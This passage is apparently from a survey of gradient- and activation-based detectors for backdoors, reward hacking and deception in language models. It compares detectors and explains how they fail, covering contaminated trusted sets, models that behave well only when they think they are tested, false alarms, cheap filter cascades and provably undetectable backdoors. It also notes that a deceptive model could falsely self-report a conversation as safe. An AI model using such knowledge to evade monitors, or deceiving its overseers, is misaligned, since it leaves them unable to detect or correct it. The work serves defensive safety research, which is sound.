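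Some of these methods translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to include useful information in its description.

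Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to look for problems. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so, and other methods supported this finding. Unlike an ordinary probe, which detects only what someone trained it to detect, a written description can mention something nobody thought to look for. But the training doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the activation and still mislead a reader.

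The work on Opus 4.6 was an audit before release, not monitoring of a model in use. Lindsey says the decline in readable reasoning has made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

Researchers can also use gradients to build tools for reading activations, such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. They build the lens by averaging Jacobians, which are tables of gradients showing how later values respond to earlier ones, over many token positions. This produces one fixed matrix per layer, so reading a new activation takes no backpropagation. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. They made the lens more reliable by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that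 gave poor readings.

Probes can still be used for more specific problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes activation probes that detect reward hacking in real time.

One monitor that Anthropic runs on Claude's conversations requires no access to activations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, follow each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

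Self-assessment is designed to catch users who misuse the model, and it depends on the model reporting honestly. A deceptive model could report that its own conversation is safe. Detectors that read activations or gradients don't rely on the model's report, but they would have to run on a similar number of conversations.

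## What the detectors share, where they differ and how they fail

The table compares the seven gradient-based detectors with Anthropic's defection probe, which uses only activations. In the last column, the gradient method's result comes first, and the figures are AUROCs unless marked F1.

| Detector | Gradient of what, with respect to what | Target | Size or direction | Data needed | Cost | Best comparison with activations |
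|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Loss, last-layer weights | All answers equally likely | Size | None | About one forward pass | 0.864 against 0.879 for feature size times energy |
| SCOD | Log-probability, weights | Every answer in turn | Both | Training inputs | 5 to 13 times a forward pass | None; 0.932 against 0.922 for output entropy |
| Grad Detect | Loss, one weight matrix per layer | "Sure" or "Unfortunately" | Direction | Labelled answers | 1.5 to 2 times a forward pass | 0.81–0.86 against 0.69–0.77 for the last layer only |
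| AGPD | Raw score, activations | Label in the training data | Direction | At least one clean sample per class | 5 minutes for CIFAR-10, after training | Clearer groups for all eight attacks compared |
| Attribution patching | Gap between "Yes" and "No", attention-head activations | Both answers | Both | Trusted set | One forward and one backward pass | 0.839 against 0.871 |
| Functional attribution | Loss, weights | Model's own answer | Direction | Trusted set | 12 seconds per case (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.982 against 0.761, with a fixed hostile reply |
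| GRIFT | Loss, adapters in five layers | Model's own reasoning | Direction | A judge's verdict on 32 answers | 2.8 minutes per answer, as reported | F1 of 0.77 against 0.65 |
| Defection probe | No gradient | None | Direction of the activations | One question with two contrasting answers | One forward pass | 0.993, activations only |

The comparisons for AGPD, attribution patching and GRIFT are fairer than the others because the researchers applied the same measure to gradients and to activations. For Grad Detect and functional attribution, they compared different methods, so the gap may have causes other than the use of gradients.

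GradNorm is the only detector in the table that discards the gradient's direction completely. The gradient's length alone seems to reveal little about how a model reached its answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradient lengths of hacks and honest answers overlapped heavily on both the logic and the maths problems.

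### The target determines what the gradient describes

At the output, the error for each answer is the network's probability minus the target's probability. Both sets of probabilities usually add up to 1, so the errors add up to zero. If there are only two possible answers, their errors are then equal and opposite, so a new target can only reverse the gradient or change its length. This makes yes-or-no questions, like those for the quirky models, an unusually easy case.

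With more than two possible answers, the target also affects the direction of the error. Suppose a network gives three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The error vectors for the second and third answers as targets have a cosine similarity of only 0.42. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so two detectors with different targets may measure quite different things about the same prompt.

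Another problem is that using the model's own answer as the target can make two gradients point in opposite directions even when the mechanism is the same. Suppose a model checks two sums in the same way and finds one true and the other false. A small change to the weights that makes "True" more likely in both cases lowers the loss on the first answer and raises it on the second. This may be why the loss traces of the quirky arithmetic model grouped first by answer and then by persona. A fixed target such as "Sure" avoids this reversal.

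The best target can also depend on something the defender doesn't know, such as which class the attacker relabelled in Chan and Ong's experiments. Without labelled anomalies, a defender can't test which target works or whether high or low scores are suspicious. Huang and colleagues found that changing the target can reverse which scores are suspicious.

### Gradients shrink as the model becomes certain

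When the target is the model's own answer, the error is 1 minus the probability of that answer. This table shows what happens in the toy classifier when its confidence in "airplane" rises from 0.9 to 0.9999:

| Quantity | Probability 0.9 | Probability 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Error against its own answer | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Length of the last-layer gradient | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| Error against a uniform target | 0.4 | 0.4999 |
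| SCOD's confidence term, p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Cosine between the winged and checkerboard gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient becomes a thousand times shorter, so a detector that treats long gradients as suspicious would rank a confident backdoor as normal. The uniform target prevents this shrinkage, but a detector that uses it would still rank the backdoor as normal, as GradNorm does.

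As the last row shows, normalising fixes the problem by dividing each gradient by its length. This leaves only the direction, which doesn't change in this example. GRIFT normalises its fingerprints, and Grad Detect gets the same effect from cosine similarity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose correlation over covariance for a related reason. Losses on anomalous cases often vary more when the weights change, and this can dominate a covariance. AGPD avoids the problem by using the raw score instead of the loss.

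Normalising the gradient doesn't help if the important tokens contributed little to it. A language model's gradient sums contributions from many tokens. If one token had a probability of 0.9 and another 0.9999, the error for the first is a thousand times as large, and dividing the total by its norm leaves that ratio unchanged. GRIFT may therefore get little signal from a confidently copied answer, even after normalising. Normalising each token's contribution before summing would give confident tokens more weight, but a predictable comma would then count as much as a token in the answer.

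Normalising can also magnify differences that don't matter. Suppose a network gives one answer a probability of 0.9998 on two inputs. The two remaining answers get 0.0001 each on the first input, and 0.00019 and 0.00001 on the second. The network behaves almost identically on both, but the cosine between the two sets of errors is only 0.89. Rounding can also erase an error completely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. Software that stores the probability in this format rounds 0.9998 up to 1, so that answer's error becomes exactly zero and normalising cannot recover it.

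Another option is to soften the probabilities by dividing the raw scores by a constant called the temperature. With two answers, a temperature of 4 turns a probability of 0.9999 into 0.91. Huang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures for GradNorm and got the best results at 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. But GradNorm's uniform target doesn't cause the shrinkage, so a higher temperature might still help other detectors.

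### Harmless novelty also changes gradients

A harmless input may cause a model to use weights that no trusted example uses. If the trusted set contains only English conversations, a request to translate Finnish will probably produce a gradient in a new direction, as a backdoor would.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran ordinary pictures, pictures with a trigger, adversarial pictures and pictures of house numbers through one backdoored CIFAR-10 network. On a map of the loss traces, the four kinds formed separate groups, with the house numbers far from the rest. This suggests that the method responds to many kinds of unusual processing. A harmless picture could therefore look at least as anomalous as one with a trigger, so an operator can't tell from an alarm alone whether anything is wrong.

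Some changes to the input have little effect on detection. In another test on a CIFAR-10 network, Lyons Keenan and colleagues added moderate noise to all the trusted images, and the AUROC of the mean correlation went from 0.984 to 0.991. Changing how images look probably doesn't hurt detection as long as the network still processes them in much the same way.

If a defender has collected some confirmed anomalies, the detector can also compare new cases with those. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest raising the anomaly score of a case that correlates with known anomalies. This would help distinguish a repeat of a known attack, but not a new attack, from an unfamiliar task.

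The defender could also add harmless cases to the trusted set as they turn up. This reduces false alarms, but anyone who approves a case because its output looks right may also approve one whose output the model produced in an abnormal way.

### When the trusted set contains the behaviour

A detector that learns from a trusted set treats everything in that set as normal. Suppose two cases have a correlation of 0.9 if they share a mechanism and 0.1 if they don't. The table shows a new case's average correlation with the trusted set. Functional attribution uses this average as the case's score, and a low score is suspicious.

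| Deceptive examples in the trusted set | Score of an honest case | Score of a deceptive case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.74 |

If more than half of the trusted examples are deceptive, the detector flags the honest cases. In practice, detection gets worse well before that, because real correlations vary from case to case. Functional attribution performed worse when only 5% of the reference images contained the trigger.

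If deception were part of a model's everyday processing, the trusted set could be almost entirely deceptive without anyone noticing. For example, if a model had learned to slant every answer towards what its developers want to hear, its trusted examples would be slanted too, so no answer would stand out. People can check the outputs of trusted examples, but checking the mechanisms behind them is the problem the detector is supposed to solve.

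A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested would be harder to judge. Developers would probably collect the trusted set during testing, so the model would have been working out whether it was being tested in every trusted example. In deployment, it would work through the same question and reach a different answer, so its strategic reasoning would look normal to a detector. The detector might still notice what the model did next, such as inserting a security flaw.

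Detectors without a trusted set can have a similar problem. GRIFT, which looks for two groups of answers, failed on the maths problems when 92% of the answers were hacks.

### Rare anomalies and false alarms

An AUROC of 0.98 sounds nearly perfect, but it can still mean mostly false alarms. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.98 then puts their centres about 2.9 standard deviations apart:

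√2 × 2.054 ≈ 2.90

Here 2.054 is the point on a standard bell curve with 98% of the area below it. A threshold that flags 1% of normal cases is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of normal cases and 0.58 below the average score of anomalies, so it flags about 72% of anomalies.

If one case in 10,000 is anomalous, then 10,000 cases produce about 100 false alarms and 0.72 catches on average, or about 140 false alarms for every catch. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and for an AUROC of 0.999:

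| Normal cases flagged | Caught, AUROC 0.98 | False alarms per catch | Caught, AUROC 0.999 | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 560 | 99.7% | 500 |
| 1% | 72% | 140 | 98% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 23 | 90% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 21% | 5 | 74% | 1.3 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, raising the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.999 hardly reduces reviewers' workload, because nearly all the alarms come from normal cases. A stricter threshold reduces it much more, and the main advantage of the detector with the higher AUROC is that it still catches most anomalies there.

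These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curves far from the centre, which small experiments can't measure. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 normal prompts without a false alarm. Each of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' language-model tests had 313 normal prompts. Real scores may also include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which would make the strict thresholds less effective than the table suggests.

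A threshold can also stop working as normal use changes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest adjusting it to running statistics of recent scores. That could keep the number of alarms steady when users start asking about new subjects. But a sudden increase in anomalies would also shift those statistics, and the threshold might then adapt to the cases it should flag.

### Putting a cheap filter first

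At its measured speed on Gemma 2 2B, functional attribution would take about 139 days to check a million outputs on one graphics card. The total would fall to about 8 days if the low-compute activation-based monitor that Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest checked every output first and sent 5% of them to functional attribution.

A filter reduces false alarms only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.98, with the monitor set to flag 5% of normal outputs and the second detector 1%. If 100 of the million outputs are anomalous, these are the results:

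| Arrangement | Anomalies caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second detector alone | 72 | 10,000 | 140 |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 64 | 500 | 8 |
| Both, with identical rankings | 72 | 10,000 | 140 |

If the two detectors rank every case identically, the monitor forwards every case the second detector would flag, so the filter saves computing time but removes no false alarms. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the filter removes 95% of the false alarms but also loses eight of the correct detections.

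Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.60 across tasks and layers between the results of an activation-based and an attribution-based detector, but this doesn't show whether the two make the same mistakes on individual cases. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their signal as independent of activation-based methods but leave measuring the degree of independence to future work.

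The monitor in this example misses about ten of the 100 anomalies. Checking a random 1% of the outputs it didn't flag would add about 9,500 runs of the slow detector, with only about a 10% chance of including any of the missed anomalies. If the monitor instead passed on 20% of normal outputs, it would miss only about two anomalies, but the total computing time would rise to about 29 days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say the right arrangement depends on whether missed anomalies or false alarms are harder to tolerate.

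### What theory rules out

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection, but someone who knows how a detector works can train a model or design inputs so that the anomalies look normal. Theoretical results show how effective this evasion could be.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. They showed that if the customer can only submit inputs and see outputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, and the customer could not feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This result assumes that the customer has realistic computing power and that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

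For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that the company can hide a backdoor even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data, just by tampering with the random numbers used in training. A customer with the weights can compute gradients efficiently, so the result also applies to gradient-based scanners. But the proof doesn't cover the usual ways of training deep networks, and it assumes the customer has to judge the model without seeing a triggered input.

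A run-time detector has the advantage of receiving the triggered input when the attacker uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the full analysis of ARC's game between an attacker and a defender. The defender has complete access to the function, and the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. If attackers could choose both, they could make it impossible for even a defender with unlimited computing power to distinguish the normal case from the backdoored one.

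The limit on ε, the share of inputs that the backdoor may affect, depends on the VC dimension. For a model with 8 billion parameters, reliable detection would be guaranteed only if ε were far below one in 8 billion, even with unlimited computing power.

In theory, rarer triggers are easier to detect. Here ε measures rarity by how many of the inputs the backdoor affects. A function that behaves normally almost everywhere and differently on one random input has to be unusual, and a defender with enough computing power can exploit that. This is consistent with AGPD and other detectors doing worse when fewer training examples contained the trigger, because ε doesn't measure how many poisoned examples the attacker used.

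Christiano and colleagues proved that detection is possible with realistic computing power for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided ε is small enough. Such detection is also possible for some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. The cryptographic barrier to efficient detection applies if the class includes every program of moderate size. The results in between depend on which functions the model can be, so they don't establish whether detection will work on an ordinary trained network.

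One of Christiano and colleagues' positive results resembles the detectors in this field. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect a trigger just by checking whether the tree used unusually many tests to reach its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the tree computed the answer.

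Checking each step of a computation separately can fail when an attacker spreads the abnormal computation over many ordinary-looking steps. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which no single step receives an unusual combination of inputs, even when the trigger is present. A detector that looks for unusual values in individual units of a neural network could fail in the same way, although Read's example doesn't involve one.

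Cryptographic hiding is harder for an attacker who can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, assumes that the model learns the rule for recognizing triggers only through the labels of its training examples. If the model can learn that rule, a defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

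Most of the backdoors in experiments on gradient-based detectors came from poisoned data, so the cryptographic worst case probably doesn't apply to them. But Kaneko's result concerns working out the trigger rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which an anomaly detector doesn't have.

Deceptive alignment differs from all these settings because there may be no attacker, and so nothing that corresponds to the game's random trigger. Christiano and colleagues are wary of defences that learn a cleaner copy of the model, since similar learning would have produced the deception. They think mechanistic defences might transfer better, though they have few examples. A developer could also have the complete record of a model's training, which the defender in their game lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record might make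 detection feasible even if the model's workings were hard to understand.
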